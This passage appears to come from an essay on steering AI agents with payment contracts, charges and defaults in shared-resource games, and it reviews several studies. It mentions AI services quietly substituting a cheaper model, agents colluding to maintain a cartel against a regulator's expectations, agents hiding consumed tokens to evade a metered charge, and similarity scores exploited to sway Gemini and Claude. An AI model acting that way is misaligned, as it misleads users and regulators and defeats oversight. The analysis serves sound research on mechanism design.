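Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen recommend treating agents as rational players with interests of their own. They call this approach "future-proof" because they expect that description to become more accurate as models improve. If they are right, a contract or an institution designed for rational agents should keep working through many generations of models, whereas a default may have to be adjusted to each model's behavior.

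Their main tool is a contract that pays for results. For example, a user may want an AI service to use its best model, but the service saves money by using a cheaper one, and the user can't tell which model it used. Saig and colleagues calculated such a contract using three old OpenAI models. The user pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it further. A short answer goes through a more expensive check, and the user pays $0.47 if the answer compares well with a reference answer. This contract was worth 14% more to the user than the best simpler one they tried.

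Such a contract may motivate the company behind an agent more than the agent itself. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen partly treat the two as one, assuming that agents will share their providers' interest in profit. But motivating the company is also useful, because companies set many defaults. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became worse at complex engineering tasks, and its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to two changes. One let the model decide how long to think, and the other set its default effort to medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret the changes as saving the provider money at users' expense. A provider whose income depended on whether the code worked would have more reason to choose a better default.

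An institution can also pay agents to coordinate. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, simulated pairs of firms that do best by adopting different technologies. Firms can agree in advance who adopts which, with compensation for the one that gets the less profitable technology, but they can also break the agreement. The institution has a fixed budget per firm to reward those that comply or punish those that don't. Larger budgets led to more coordination, and rewards worked better than punishments at every budget. The simulated firms copy others that earn more, so they respond to payoffs by design. The model also assumes that every unit the institution spends changes a firm's payoff by one unit, with nothing lost to monitoring.

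The argument that incentives are future-proof depends on agents becoming rational in the way designers expect. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to treating their own choices as evidence about what others will do. Agents that reason this way might cooperate with similar agents where standard theory predicts defection, for example by maintaining a cartel that a regulator expected to collapse. Claude Fable 5.1's generosity is a different problem, since an agent can be perfectly rational and still value things the designer left out of the payoffs. Incentives may well become more dependable as models improve, but designers will still have to measure what agents value.

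### The case for defaults

A default needs no enforcement. Setting one may take a single line of text, and users with unusual needs can still choose any other option. A tax or quota usually requires an authority that can impose it, and there may be no such authority when the agents belong to different companies. Montero-Porras and colleagues call defaults a potentially cost-effective way to protect shared resources, though they also warn about harmful defaults.

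A default can also help agents that calculate poorly, because an agent can follow a good default without understanding the game. Some models in the interrogation game may have misread the payoffs, and a default could help models like these.

### Persistence, exploitation and cost

In the human version of the resource game, the cooperative default lowered extraction for only two or three rounds, and neither default had a detectable effect after the researchers removed it. The effect of a charge should last longer while the charge is in force, because agents no longer gain by leaving the default. But if the designer removes the charge, agents that calculate their best responses would return to 18.4. Language models may be slower to change than people. In the games of Han and colleagues, a model's own last move affected its next one more than its partner's last move did. Such agents could keep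 a good default for longer, but they could also respond slowly to a new charge.

A default offers little protection against exploitation. As in the earlier example, users are most tempted to switch their agents to selfish settings when everyone else keeps the cooperative default. The charge removes nearly all of this temptation, but it gives agents a reason to hide what they take. If the system charges for only half the tokens, chosen at random, the effective charge falls to 0.43 and the equilibrium rises to about 15 tokens each. If the designer returned the money without weakening the charge further, players would then earn 12.0 each, which still achieves three-quarters of the possible gain over having no charge. If agents can choose which tokens to hide, the charge could fail completely. Similarity scores can be exploited too, since a high score led Gemini and Claude to cooperate even when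 the prompt said that it came from coin tosses.

Most of the work in using a default is testing its value and wording on each model, and again after upgrades. A charge needs similar tests, plus a way to count tokens, collect payments and return the money. In the resource game, that money comes to three-quarters of everything the group earns, so the players would have to trust whoever holds it. A charge is probably too elaborate for four agents sharing a small budget. It makes more sense for a large platform that already meters what its users consume.

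### Testing both together

None of these studies gave language models a pre-filled value and changed their payoffs in the same experiment. The closest ones combined payoffs with another starting setting: a persona in the interrogation game, a similarity score in Kundu and colleagues' study, and a description of the recipient in Perrault and Wilder's. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite an experiment on people by Ghesla and colleagues, which used prosocial defaults with and without a substantial cost for opting out. Neither version affected later, unrelated prosocial behaviour.

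A direct test could have groups of agents play ten rounds of the resource game with a default of 11, a default of 23 or no default, each with and without the charge. If agents mostly calculate, the charge should lower extraction and the defaults should hardly matter after the first few rounds. If they mostly keep the default they are given, the defaults should matter and the charge should have little effect. If they do both, they should keep the default of 11 for longer when there is a charge, because a player who leaves it would gain 0.04 instead of 8.55.
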